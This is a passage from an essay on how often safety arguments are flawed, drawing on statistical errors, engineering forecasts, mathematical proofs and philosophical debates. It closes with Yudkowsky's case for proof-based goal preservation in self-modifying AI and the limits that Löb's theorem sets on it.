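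Of the 27 errors that García-Berthou and Alcaraz could assess, only one seemed to move a result across the usual 5 percent threshold for significance. That is one in 244 results, or 0.4 percent, although a single case is a weak basis for a rate. A much larger sample comes from psychology, with more than 250,000 p-values published in eight journals between 1985 and 2013. Half of the papers in that sample contained an inconsistent p-value, and one in eight contained an inconsistency that may have changed the conclusion.

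García-Berthou and Alcaraz made a statistical error of their own in a separate analysis, which tested whether the last digits of published statistics were evenly spread, as they thought honest rounding would make them. *Error in statistical tests of error in statistical tests* (Jeng, 2006) showed that their test did not suit such data and that a correct one found no significant unevenness. *(Errors in statistical tests)3* (Phillips, MacLehose and Kaufman, 2008) then doubled the sample of p-values and found that the digits were clearly uneven after all. It gave the likely cause as a preference for publishing significant results, not careless rounding. The original paper had therefore reached the right conclusion about unevenness with the wrong test, and had probably explained it wrongly. Its reviewers had missed the faulty test, and readers had opened the paper more than 25,000 times before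 Jeng corrected it.

Researchers can now use AI to look for errors on a larger scale. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues ran a checker based on GPT-5 on 2,500 papers from two leading AI conferences and a journal. It flagged an average of 4.7 objective mistakes per paper, more than half of them in mathematics. Depending on the venue, 24 to 36 percent of papers had at least one potentially substantive mistake, defined broadly as one that could change a result, alter its interpretation or confuse a typical reader. Examples include a flawed step in the proof of a theorem about neural networks and a dataset described as a hundred times larger than it was, which might mislead readers without affecting the paper's results. The share of papers whose main conclusion fails must be lower, but the study does not provide it.

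### Failures of model and theory

No routine check reveals that a model omits something important, the way redoing a calculation can reveal an arithmetic error. Such an omission led the Castle Bravo bomb's designers to underestimate its yield. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The designers were specialists in a hard science who knew how much was at stake, so expertise and motivation are not enough to prevent such failures.

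Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age was too low by a factor of more than a hundred. His colleagues could have checked every line of his work without finding the problem, because nobody yet knew of radioactive decay. Some mistakes last a long time even when the evidence is available. Ord and colleagues mention that biologists counted 48 human chromosomes for more than 30 years before settling on 46.

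These cases show that serious work can fail because its model or theory is wrong. We can't use them to estimate how often this happens, because historians remember the bomb that exceeded its predicted yield, but nobody has counted the comparable predictions that were adequate.

Analysts may also check an argument's calculations without checking its model. Gwern Branwen's essay *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, whom a colleague asked before the first nuclear test to check a calculation of the probability that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Hamming found the arithmetic apparently correct, but said he could not vouch for the formulas for how oxygen and nitrogen would react, since no experiment had reached the necessary energies. The colleague replied that he had wanted Hamming to check the arithmetic, not the physics. In the terms of Ord and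 colleagues, Hamming's check raised P(C), the probability that the calculations were correct, but did not change P(M|T), the probability that the model was adequate.

### Forecasts and outcomes

For a few technologies, we can compare a calculated risk with what happened. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger, wrote in an appendix to its report that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight ranged from about one in 100 to one in 100,000. The high figures came from working engineers and the low ones from managers. By the end of the programme in 2011, NASA had flown 135 missions and lost two shuttles, or about one for every 68 missions.

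If the managers had been right, the chance of losing two or more shuttles in 135 flights would have been

(135 × 134 ÷ 2) × (10⁻⁵)² ≈ 9 × 10⁻⁷

or slightly less than one in a million. On the engineers' figure it would have been 39 percent. The managers' estimate was therefore almost certainly wrong. But it was hardly a careful argument, so its failure is only weak evidence about serious analyses.

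Nuclear engineers made a more thorough forecast. The Reactor Safety Study, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975, put the chance of a core meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so at that rate we would expect about one meltdown. There have been at least five: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011.

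The comparison is not entirely fair, because the study analysed American reactors and Chernobyl's design was very different. A single tsunami also caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima. If those count as one accident, there have been three accidents, compared with the one that the forecast implies. Even if the forecast were right, three or more would happen by chance about 8 percent of the time. The forecast may have been too low by a factor of three to five, a much smaller error than the Shuttle managers made.

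A record like this can test only forecasts of fairly frequent events. No operating history could distinguish a risk of one in a billion a year from one in a million. Ord and colleagues suggest testing forecasts of rarer events indirectly. If the same argument also predicts how often smaller accidents occur, analysts can compare those predictions with experience. This test is useful only where small and large accidents have the same causes.

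### Wrong proofs and false theorems

Branwen's survey of the evidence, which he admits is almost entirely anecdotal, suggests that faulty proofs are common even in mathematics, where a valid proof leaves no room for doubt about its conclusion. Ralph Boas, who edited the journal *Mathematical Reviews*, is said to have remarked that most new results were true but that the proofs were wrong perhaps half the time. An acquaintance of the computer scientist Leslie Lamport guessed that the error rate was a third. A mathematician whom Anders Sandberg asked put the share of seriously flawed papers at 1 percent. All of these are guesses, and they may refer to different degrees of error.

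*From Euler to Today* (Rivin, 2025) used AI to review tens of thousands of mathematics papers and reported error rates from 3.6 percent in geometric topology to 13.6 percent in history and overview papers. These results are inconclusive. Nobody checked a sample of the AI's verdicts to see how reliable they were, and the paper gives the rate for category theory as 6.1 percent in some places and zero in others. The system also reported problems in seven papers by Leonhard Euler, but in four of those cases it judged its own proof to be wrong as well.

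Whether a theorem is true matters more for safety than how good its proof is, and Branwen's main observation is that faulty proofs usually have true conclusions. When German publishers prepared David Hilbert's collected papers, they found so many errors that they hired the mathematician Olga Taussky-Todd to correct them. According to Gian-Carlo Rota, she worked for three years and could fix everything without major changes to the theorems, except for one late paper that claimed to prove the continuum hypothesis. Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem stood for 11 years before Percy Heawood found the flaw in it, but mathematicians proved the theorem in 1976 with the help of a computer.

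When a published proof is flawed, sometimes the theorem is false too. In 1908 Josip Plemelj published a solution to Hilbert's 21st problem, and mathematicians accepted it until Andrei Bolibruch found a counterexample in 1989.

After a proof fails, it can take decades to learn whether the theorem is true. Branwen cites the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a map built from polynomials can be reversed. Several mathematicians published proofs for two variables, and for years others treated the statement as a theorem. In the 1960s Anatoli Vitushkin constructed a map showing that none of the known proofs could be valid, but his map was not polynomial, so the conjecture remained open. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that in 2026 AI helped find a counterexample to the general conjecture, which covers any number of variables.

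The best recent evidence on whether published theorems are true comes from *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026). The team translated the main results of 50 papers from this top mathematics journal into Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check proofs. In an audit with AI, they found that seven of the papers had left out an assumption without which the theorem was false as stated. Most of these omissions were trivial. One paper didn't say that a set must be non-empty, and another stated a result for all degrees that fails for degree 2. After the team restored the intended statements, other groups submitted machine-checked proofs, covering 40 of the 50 by October 2026.

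Any false theorem in the collection must therefore be among the remaining ten. The 50 papers are not a random sample, because Browning and colleagues started with the theorems that were easiest to state in Lean. The 40 successes also do not show that the published proofs are correct, since a formal proof may prove the same theorem in a different way.

The missing assumptions were harmless to expert readers, who know the conventions of their field. They could be more serious in a safety argument, because an engineer who applies a theorem as written might use it in a case that its author excluded without saying so.

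The difference between a wrong proof and a false theorem also changes the calculation of risk. Suppose that a theorem, if true, rules out catastrophe. An invalid proof can then lead to catastrophe only if the theorem is false, so the remaining risk is

P(X) = P(¬A) × P(false theorem|¬A) × P(X|false theorem)

Suppose, for illustration, that half of all proofs are wrong, as in Boas's remark. Suppose also that one in 50 of the wrong proofs has a false conclusion, and that catastrophe follows in one in ten of those cases. The risk of catastrophe is then 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. This is far below the one-in-two rate of faulty proofs, but a million times higher than one in a billion.

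Flawed proofs in mathematics seldom have false conclusions, but the reason may not hold in other fields. Branwen thinks mathematicians have a good sense of which statements are true before they can prove them, so they mostly try to prove true ones. That sense is separate evidence for a statement, even when the proof is faulty. In psychology, he observes, faulty methods have usually led to wrong results. Sandberg doubts that mathematicians' intuition extends beyond their own domain, and sees no similar "nose for truth" in risk assessment. An analyst who has never seen a system like the one under review has little reason to expect a flawed safety proof to have a true conclusion.

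### Which rate applies to a new argument?

Every argument belongs to many classes, which may have different error rates. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. A narrower class resembles the new argument more closely but contains fewer cases from which to estimate a rate. The supernova argument for RHIC, for example, was a published physics paper, a chain of some 30 steps and a safety assessment for a new machine. There are many physics papers, but most of them are unlike a safety assessment. Safety assessments for colliders are much more relevant, but there have been only a few, and one of them had the gap that Tegmark and Bostrom found after five years.

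Dividing an argument into theory, model and calculation helps a little, because each part can have its own reference class. Dosing and p-value errors are relevant to the calculations, and the record of engineering forecasts is relevant to the model. An analyst can then adjust for the number of steps, the novelty of the subject and the amount of checking, but these adjustments still rest on judgement.

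The corrected risk depends heavily on the choice of reference class, but it is usually well above a very small reported figure. The report that gives a risk of one in a billion is an example, if the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is still assumed to be one in 1,000. With the raw MEDLINE retraction rate, the lowest in this section, the corrected risk is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, or 64 times the reported figure. With the top of the modelled range, one in 100, it is about one in 100,000.

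P(¬A) and P(X|¬A) have to refer to the same kind of flaw. If P(¬A) includes trivial slips, most flawed arguments will still have true conclusions, so P(X|¬A) should be low. It should be higher if P(¬A) includes only fatal errors. An analyst who combined the 88 percent from the spreadsheet audits with the chance of disaster after a fatal modelling error would greatly overstate the risk.

### Errors that nobody finds

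All these counts leave out errors nobody has noticed. Bianchi and colleagues estimated how many their checker missed by inserting 90 mistakes into copies of their own papers, of which it found 60 percent. Human reviewers confirmed 83 percent of the 316 reports they checked on other papers. If both figures held for the whole sample, the true average would be 4.7 × 0.83 ÷ 0.60, or about 6.5 mistakes per paper.

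Planted errors also show which kinds of mistakes reviewers miss. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors, and together they found 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Seven cases are not many, and planted errors may differ from natural ones. But the neglected lithium-7 at Castle Bravo was also an omission, and a reviewer who reads only what is on the page is unlikely to notice one.

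Human review can also miss mistakes. Browning and colleagues reviewed all 50 of their formal statements by hand, and AI then found mistakes in 11 of them.

### Arguments that reach the wanted conclusion

Errors are more likely to survive when they support the answer people hope for, because analysts tend to look for mistakes in unwelcome results and may stop checking welcome ones. Ord and colleagues call this expectation bias and consider it a likely source of error in risk models, among both advocates and opponents of a technology. Published statistics show evidence of it. In *Preventing statistical errors in scientific journals*, Nuijten (2016) writes that reporting errors systematically favour significant results. She considers the most prominent explanation to be publication bias, the tendency of journals to accept significant findings more readily.

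The same selection can make published safety arguments much less reliable than the average analysis. Suppose developers propose 1,000 systems, 900 of them unsafe, and each system gets one analysis. One percent of the analyses are flawed, and a flawed analysis always concludes that the system is safe. The sound analyses clear 99 safe systems and reject 891 unsafe ones. The ten flawed analyses clear one safe system and nine unsafe ones.

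If developers publish only the favourable reports, readers will see 109 reports, of which ten are flawed. A published argument therefore has about a 9 percent chance of being flawed, although only 1 percent of all the analyses were. Nine of the ten flawed reports also describe an unsafe system. The effect would be much smaller if most of the proposed systems were safe. With 900 safe systems and 100 unsafe ones, only about 1.1 percent of the published reports would be flawed, and one of the ten flawed reports would describe an unsafe system.

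## Does the correction make everything look dangerous?

Even the lowest of these error rates is far above one in a billion, so the correction raises almost every very small risk estimate in a careful report. Some critics think this proves too much. Since no argument is certain to be sound, none can show that an activity is perfectly safe, so the correction might seem to forbid everything.

### Pencils and lottery tickets

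Ord and colleagues answer this objection with the example of a dropped pencil. Nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. But nobody knows of a plausible way for it to do so, and in that case refusing to drop the pencil seems just as likely to be fatal. A decision depends on the difference between the two risks:

P(X|drop) − P(X|hold)

If we are equally ignorant about both, the difference is zero, however large each risk may be.

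A collider is different because physicists had worked out in some detail how it might cause a catastrophe, and nobody had described a comparable danger in leaving it switched off. Such a danger is conceivable, since an experiment might reveal a natural hazard early enough for people to prepare, and a defender of the collider could set that benefit against the risk. The reply about the pencil therefore relies on a judgement about which mechanisms are plausible enough to make one choice riskier than the other, and Ord and colleagues give no rule for making that judgement. They accept a remaining risk if it is small enough for the stakes.

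Some tiny probabilities are also well founded. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky observed that lottery ticket sellers would go broke if combinatorics could not correctly predict a one-in-100-million chance of winning. If a lottery sells 100 million tickets for each draw, the calculation predicts about one winning ticket. If the true chance were one in a million, about 100 tickets would win, and the organisers would notice the mistake after a single draw.

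Yudkowsky contrasts this with confident opinion. He describes an experiment in which people judged which of two causes of death was more common and stated the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of a million to one or higher, they were right 90 percent of the time, which would justify odds of only nine to one. They were not experts, but he reports similar overconfidence among engineers and doctors. He guesses that when an expert without actuarial data or a precisely confirmed model says "a million to one", the real odds are something like 20 to one. He adds that experts who gave an event a one-in-a-million chance have surely been wrong more than once in a million times, even when they relied on strict calculation.

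A safety argument for a new technology usually falls between these cases. Its calculation may be as careful as the lottery's, but nobody has tested its model against millions of outcomes.

Even for a lottery, the right probability depends on what counts as winning. In a footnote to *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, Alexander imagines an official who declares everyone a winner and splits the jackpot a billion ways. If receiving a billionth of the jackpot counts, the chance of this happening is probably greater than one in a billion by itself, so it should raise the estimate.

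### Can doubt be overdone?

In 2010, LessWrong members debated how far doubt from outside an argument should go. In the post *Advancing Certainty*, komponisto objected to Yudkowsky's remark that he could not make a million statements as authoritative as "The Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once. Komponisto considered this image misleading because anyone who made a million statements would get tired and make mistakes. Komponisto preferred to imagine a computer that applies one model of the world to thousands of cases and prints a probability for each. If the model gives a very low probability, komponisto argued, we should accept it unless we have a good reason to think the model is wrong.

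Komponisto agreed that models can be wrong, but held that a belief about the chance of error needs evidence like any other belief about the world. "Science has been wrong before" is too vague to count as evidence. Once scientists understand why Lord Kelvin misjudged the age of the Earth, they can avoid his mistake, so it is weaker evidence that a calculation made today is wrong.

Komponisto is right to ask for reasons, but the error counts in journals, hospitals and mathematics are such reasons. The people who made those errors could have learned from Kelvin's mistake, and knowing about radioactivity doesn't keep anyone from overlooking another effect that hasn't been discovered yet.

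One reader of the post went to the opposite extreme, proposing that anyone who makes one error in 100,000 calculations should never give a probability below one in 100,000. Under that rule, nobody could say that a lottery ticket has a one-in-100-million chance of winning.

Alexander published his own post in December of that year, and said in the discussion that he disagreed with a lot of *Advancing Certainty*. His most extreme example of a missing correction comes from a creationist, who calculated that the odds against a living cell assembling by chance were 10 to the power of 4,478,296 to one, and concluded that God must have created it. Alexander grants that the arithmetic is probably right, but the creationist wrongly assumed that, without a creator, all the proteins of a cell would have to come together at random. Allowing even a small chance that this model did not apply would have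 outweighed the calculation.

In the discussion, the two turned out to agree on more than their posts suggested. Komponisto accepted that no election forecast deserves a confidence of 0.999999999. The objection was to people who call a probability such as 0.001 overconfident whatever the evidence for it. Komponisto had given that probability for a defendant's guilt after studying a murder case in detail, and had then backed away from it under social pressure.

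Alexander still doubted that komponisto could judge a thousand such trials and be wrong only once, even with a computer's help. He suggested that they both answer a large number of factual questions, state their confidence in each answer and compare their scores. The day before, he had taken a similar test and missed two of the ten questions he answered with 96 percent confidence. Ten questions are too few to prove much, but testing is a sensible way to settle the dispute because it measures how often people are wrong instead of relying on a general feeling that they are overconfident. It works only for questions whose answers we can look up, so we can't use it for most catastrophes.

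Alexander also wrote that his post was not a fully general argument against high confidence, and that a probability of 10⁻²⁰ may be right for situations that are very complex or have many mutually exclusive outcomes.

### The probability that decides the result

For many safety arguments, the harder problem is estimating P(X|¬A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues wrote that, for the LHC, few would dispute that "we really have very little idea" of its value. Yet the corrected risk depends almost entirely on it. For example, if a report gives a risk of one in a billion and its argument has a 0.01 chance of being flawed, the corrected risk is about one in a billion plus 0.01 × P(X|¬A).

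| Probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Added risk | Added risk compared with the reported one |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁸ | 10 times |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 times |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 5 million times |

The largest added risk is 500,000 times the smallest, even though the report and the chance of a flaw are the same in every row. An engineer might readily accept the smallest but stop the project because of the largest.

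It is easy to choose a value that is far too high if we forget that a flawed argument may have a true conclusion. A discussion under *Advancing Certainty* shows how absurd the results can be. Suppose, to put figures on it, that a lottery ticket has a one-in-100-million chance of winning 10 million dollars, so that it is worth ten cents on average. The buyer has a one-in-1,000 chance of having miscalculated. If a miscalculation meant a certain win, the ticket would be worth

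0.001 × $10,000,000 = $10,000

and everyone should buy as many as possible. The reader who worked through this case replied that a wrong calculation gives no positive information about the right answer. If the buyer has made a mistake, the best estimate of the ticket's value is what lottery tickets are usually worth, which is less than they cost.

The same default of returning to what seemed likely before the argument works for a lottery because everyone knows roughly what tickets are worth. It helps much less with advanced AI because people start from very different views. Some expect such systems to be harmless unless a long series of things goes wrong, while others think catastrophe is likely unless someone finds a way to prevent it.

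Suppose one person from each group reads the same safety argument for an advanced AI system, which puts the risk at one in a billion. Both think there is a 0.01 chance that the argument is flawed. The optimist puts P(X|¬A), the risk if it is flawed, at one in a million and gets a total risk of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸. The pessimist puts it at 0.5 and gets 0.005. The argument has lowered each person's estimate by a factor of roughly 100, but the ratio between their estimates is almost as large as before.

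Better checking would lower the pessimist's total, but perhaps not enough. For the total to reach one in a million, the chance of a flaw would have to fall to two in a million, about a thirtieth of the raw retraction rate in MEDLINE.

A safety argument that makes a more modest claim brings the optimist's and pessimist's estimates much closer together. If the stated risk is one in 100 instead of one in a billion, the optimist's corrected figure is about 1 percent and the pessimist's about 1.5 percent. The stated risk is large enough to matter in both figures, so their disagreement about P(X|¬A) has less effect.

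An estimate of P(X|¬A) therefore needs evidence of its own. One source is the record of similar systems that operated without such an argument. Another is an analysis of what a catastrophe would require, such as the RHIC reviewers' list of conditions for a dangerous strangelet. A third is the presence of safeguards that would still work if the argument failed. If people remove those safeguards because they trust the argument, P(X|¬A) may be higher than the risk seemed before the argument existed.

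It also helps to separate the kinds of flaw. Suppose that 90 percent of possible flaws are slips after which the probability of catastrophe is still only one in a million, and 10 percent are errors in the model after which it is one in 100. Then

P(X|¬A) = (0.9 × 10⁻⁶) + (0.1 × 10⁻²) ≈ 0.001

Nearly all of this comes from the errors in the model, so an analyst who wants a better estimate should ask what would happen if the model were wrong, and can largely ignore the slips.

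### Large conclusions from small probabilities

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell has extended the correction to a debate about the far future. *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025) cites Ord and colleagues and defends longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a moral priority. Chappell argues that a 1 percent chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the stakes high in expectation, even if a model that deserves 99 percent confidence implies that they are low. If the favoured model values a project at 1 and a rival model values it at a million, for example, the expected value is

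(0.99 × 1) + (0.01 × 1,000,000) ≈ 10,001

Almost all of this comes from the model that is probably wrong, just as most of a corrected risk can come from the case where the safety argument is flawed.

Chappell criticized, among others, an earlier paper by the philosopher David Thorstad about the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that the risk of human extinction is high now but will soon fall to a very low level. If the risk stayed high, preventing one extinction would gain little, since another would soon follow. Thorstad had argued that the hypothesis is "probably false". Chappell replied that to defeat longtermism, Thorstad would have to show that the hypothesis is so improbable that even the value of an enormous future could not make up for the low probability.

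Thorstad responded in December 2025 by criticizing what he calls the nontrivial probability gambit. He argues that longtermists answer doubts about a bold claim by giving it a modest-looking probability, such as 1 percent, without offering substantial new evidence for it. He quotes a blogger who reasons that if an estimate of 10⁵² future people has a 0.01 percent chance of being right, there are still 10⁴⁸ future people in expectation.

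Thorstad objects that anyone can invent more such claims, such as that a dictator named Carol will torture all living beings for a very long time, or that everyone in the future will have to listen to endless Christmas carols. He would give the claim about Christmas carols a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Many of these claims exclude one another, so most must have tiny probabilities. He concludes that a bold claim about the far future should have a negligible probability until someone argues for a higher one.

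The time of perils hypothesis also combines several claims, at least in the versions that lead to the largest values. Extinction risk must be very high this century, perhaps 10 to 20 percent. It must then fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries and stay low for a million or even a billion years. Thorstad doesn't find it obvious that the probability that all these claims are true is near 1 percent, or even near 10⁻¹⁵.

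Repeating the gambit also makes the conclusion much less likely. If a conclusion needs 12 independent assumptions, each with a probability of 1 percent, the probability that all of them are true is 10⁻²⁴.

Chappell replied that Thorstad had misread him. He said the 1 percent was an illustration, and that his post warned against judging a project by the single most likely model. He did not think that calling the hypothesis "probably false", or the arguments for it "inconclusive", settled whether its probability is negligible. He also rejected the idea that one side's starting assumptions should be accepted by default, because reasonable people disagree about which claims are initially implausible. He finds the time of perils far more credible than the carols.

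Chappell and Thorstad agree on more than the tone of their exchange suggests. In his original post, Chappell accepts that high stakes on one side may cancel high stakes on the other, which is how Ord and colleagues dealt with the pencil. He adds in a footnote that people may give a claim a vanishingly small probability if they sincerely think it deserves one, as he does with "Pascalian muggers", imaginary strangers who promise astronomical rewards in return for a small payment. Thorstad does not dispute how expected values work. They disagree about how probable the hypothesis is and who has to argue for a figure.

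How bold a hypothesis looks can also depend on its wording. One reader of Chappell's post argued that giving a vast future a 10 percent chance requires believing that extinction risk in each distant century is incredibly low, and that this seems as overconfident as dismissing that future outright. The reader later withdrew the objection. If the risk in the Nth century falls only in proportion to 1/N, the expected length of the future is unlimited, and a risk of 1/N is hardly overconfident after N centuries of survival.

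Both positions apply to safety arguments. Chappell's reasoning implies that a probably sound argument is not enough to make a risk negligible, which is the same point the correction makes. Thorstad's demand for evidence applies most strongly to P(X|¬A), the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed. Counts of errors support the claim that arguments fail more than once in a billion times, but they don't support any particular value for P(X|¬A).

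The correction adds little risk when a catastrophe requires several unlikely conditions. If it required four independent conditions, each with a probability of 1 in 100 even when the safety argument is flawed, P(X|¬A) would be 10⁻⁸. With a 1 in 100 chance of a flaw, the added risk would be 10⁻¹⁰. A strangelet disaster needs several unlikely conditions. Optimists and pessimists disagree about whether an AI catastrophe needs many or few.

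Some philosophers would avoid the problem by ignoring very small probabilities, but they disagree about where to stop. Thorstad mentions thresholds of about 10⁻⁵ from the Marquis de Condorcet, 10⁻⁶ from Émile Borel and 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ from Bradley Monton. The correction would still be needed under such a rule, because it can move a probability above the threshold. In Ord and colleagues' worked example, the reported probability of one in a billion is well below Borel's threshold, but the corrected figure of 1.001 in a million is just above it.

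### Doubts about doubts

Ord and colleagues apply the correction to their own paper. They suppose, very pessimistically, that there is a 90 percent chance that their argument is wrong and that people should take reported risks at face value. In their example, the report gives 10⁻⁹ and their method gives about 10⁻⁶. Combining the two yields

(0.9 × 10⁻⁹) + (0.1 × 10⁻⁶) ≈ 10⁻⁷

Even with this much doubt about the method, the estimate is about a hundred times higher than the report's. At 99 percent doubt, it would still be about 11 times higher.

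They also say that their method could lead to wrong conclusions only if decision theory itself were flawed. This is too strong, because a correct theory still gives wrong results when its inputs are wrong. Their figure of 10⁻⁶ assumes a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if the report's argument fails. For someone who thinks that chance would still be one in a billion, the correction does not change the estimate.

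If we should doubt the report, and then doubt the method for doubting it, it is not obvious where to stop. David Hume described this regress in 1739 in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (Book 1, Part 4, Section 1). The rules of mathematics are certain, he wrote, but people make mistakes in applying them, so even a proof gives us only a probability. No mathematician fully trusts a new proof at first. Confidence grows each time the mathematician rechecks it, grows further when friends approve it, and is greatest when the whole learned world accepts it.

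But we can also make mistakes when we estimate that probability, so Hume argued that we must reduce our confidence again. The same argument then requires a third reduction, and so on without end. He concluded that following this reasoning consistently would lead to a "total extinction of belief and evidence".

Hume did not expect this to happen to anyone. He thought that nature compels people to form beliefs, and that such remote reflections are too strained to affect those beliefs much. He took the regress to show that belief does not rest on reasoning alone.

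His calculation also has a gap. If each round of doubt multiplies confidence by 0.9, only 35 percent remains after ten rounds and about half a percent after fifty. But multiplying in this way keeps only the first term of the formula for confidence and drops the second, which covers the case where the judgement is faulty but the belief is true anyway. Suppose that each faulty judgement sends us back to a starting probability of 0.5. Each round then gives

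new confidence = (0.9 × old confidence) + (0.1 × 0.5)

However often we repeat this, confidence approaches the 0.5 we started with and never goes below it.

Confidence doesn't have to fall even that far, because later doubts can be smaller than earlier ones. If the first round removes a tenth of our confidence, the second a hundredth, the third a thousandth and so on, about 89 percent remains after the infinite series, even if we drop the second term each time as Hume did.

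More importantly, doubt about an estimate is not automatically a reason to lower it. Suppose an analyst thinks that arguments of a certain kind fail at a rate of either one in 100, with probability 0.1, or one in 10,000, with probability 0.9. The chance that the next one is flawed is the average:

P(¬A) = (0.1 × 0.01) + (0.9 × 0.0001) = 0.00109

Suppose the analyst is also unsure about the 0.1, and thinks 0.05 and 0.15 equally likely. The average is still 0.1, so the result doesn't change. Further doubt changes the figure only if the analyst has a reason to think the previous estimate was too high or too low. A single value of P(¬A) can therefore account for every level of doubt, provided it reflects everything the analyst knows about how such estimates go wrong.

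### Can a proof have a probability?

The last objection concerns the meaning of P(A). Whether a proof is valid depends only on logic, and standard probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1 and every contradiction a probability of 0. An ideal reasoner, who could see all the logical consequences of every statement, would therefore never give a proof's validity a probability of 0.99.

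People and computers have limited time and make mistakes. One reader of *Advancing Certainty*, writing about "error-prone hardware", noted that standard theory assumes a reasoner that never malfunctions, and that it isn't clear which theory suits one that does. For a limited reasoner, P(A) is the probability that a proof of this kind, given how much it has been checked, contains no serious error. Similarly, a distant digit of pi that nobody has computed is already fixed, but it is reasonable to give each of the ten possibilities a probability of 0.1. Once two separate programs have produced the same digit, it is reasonable to be nearly certain of it.

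In his 2008 essay *Infinite Certainty*, Yudkowsky draws the underlying distinction between the fact that 2 + 2 = 4 and a person's confidence in it. The fact can hold everywhere and always even if the person is less than 100 percent confident. Hume's mathematician is another example, since each check makes his proof more credible but doesn't affect whether it is valid.

These probabilities don't satisfy all the usual axioms. Suppose a reader is certain of every premise of a 30-step proof and gives each step a 0.999 chance of being correct. If errors in different steps are independent, the chance that the whole proof is correct is 0.999³⁰, or about 0.97. Yet if the proof is in fact valid, the axioms require the reader to be certain of the conclusion too. The formula of Ord and colleagues is still usable, because it needs only two exclusive cases, one where the argument is sound and one where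 it isn't. The reader can treat the proof's soundness like any other unknown fact.

Even an ideal reasoner might need the correction for a safety proof, because a proof with valid steps is still unsound if its mathematical description does not fit the real machine and its surroundings. Logic alone cannot establish that fit, because it depends on facts about the world.

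## Could a proof have made a Friendly AI certain to be safe?

Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the term Friendly AI for an advanced AI built so that its goals are, and remain, good for people. In the 2000s, his plans for building one relied heavily on mathematical proof. An AI that can rewrite its own program might damage its goals in the process, so he mainly wanted the AI to prove, before each rewrite, that the new version would pursue the same goals as the old one. Some readers concluded that he was promising an AI that would certainly behave well, which is a broader claim.

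A proof of this kind is about the AI's program and does not show that the AI's actions will turn out well. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues expected no guarantees about the results of an AI's interactions with the world, but thought strong guarantees about its motivations and how it rewrites itself might be possible.

The preserved goals could also be the wrong ones. Yudkowsky had already described this failure in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), his proposal for what a Friendly AI should aim at. Programmers might build an AI that improves itself by deduction and has a nearly 100 percent chance of preserving some property, but not understand what that property makes the AI do.

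### Ten steps or ten thousand

Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explained in a September 2005 mailing-list message why he wanted proof. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) reprints the message. He granted that a proof is not certain, because its axioms might contradict each other. But he wrote that if the axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as one of ten, because the steps are not independent sources of failure.

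Most long arguments get weaker as they grow. Suppose each step has a one-in-10,000 chance of an error, the rate that Ord and colleagues assumed for the supernova argument. The chance of at least one error in ten steps, and then in ten thousand, is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)¹⁰ ≈ 0.001

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The second figure applies to a mathematician who writes out ten thousand steps by hand. Yudkowsky was thinking of machine-verified proofs, like those that engineers use for computer chips, where people choose the intermediate results and a program checks every step. If the checking program works, the remaining doubt is about the axioms, which all the steps share. With a 1 percent chance that the axioms are wrong, the whole proof has a 1 percent chance of failing, whether it has ten steps or ten thousand, and checking it again doesn't lower that chance.

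For a proof to make its conclusion certain, its axioms must be true, not just consistent. The axiom "This memory cell changes only when a program writes to it" is consistent, but it may be false of a real chip. When Yudkowsky announced *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* in 2013, he said that proofs are as strong as their axioms, and that if those axioms are true, there is no significant extra chance of failure per step.

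The same announcement gives Yudkowsky's reason for caring so much about failures that add up. Suppose an AI rewrites itself a billion times, and each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goals. The goals would then have about a 10⁻⁴³⁴ chance of surviving. To keep the total risk below 1 percent, the chance per rewrite would have to be below about 10⁻¹¹. Testing could hardly establish this, since 95 percent confidence would require some 300 billion trials without a failure. Proof seemed more promising to him because the early rewrites would take place inside a computer chip, an unusually predictable environment where simple axioms might be very nearly true.

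He wrote that the point of something like proof was to avoid a separate chance of disaster at every rewrite, not to achieve "some chimera of absolute safety-feeling".

The total chance of failure across an AI's rewrites could also stay low without proof. If the chance is one in 100 for the first rewrite and falls tenfold each time, the total stays just above 1 percent however many rewrites follow. But someone would have to explain why each rewrite is ten times safer than the last.

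Even the narrower proof was hard to get. An agent might act only after proving that the action serves its goal. To approve a successor that works the same way, it would have to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem, a relative of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, rules this out. A consistent system of the usual kind can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" only for statements that it can already prove. The agent could therefore fully trust only a successor with a weaker proof system, and the proof system would weaken with each generation.

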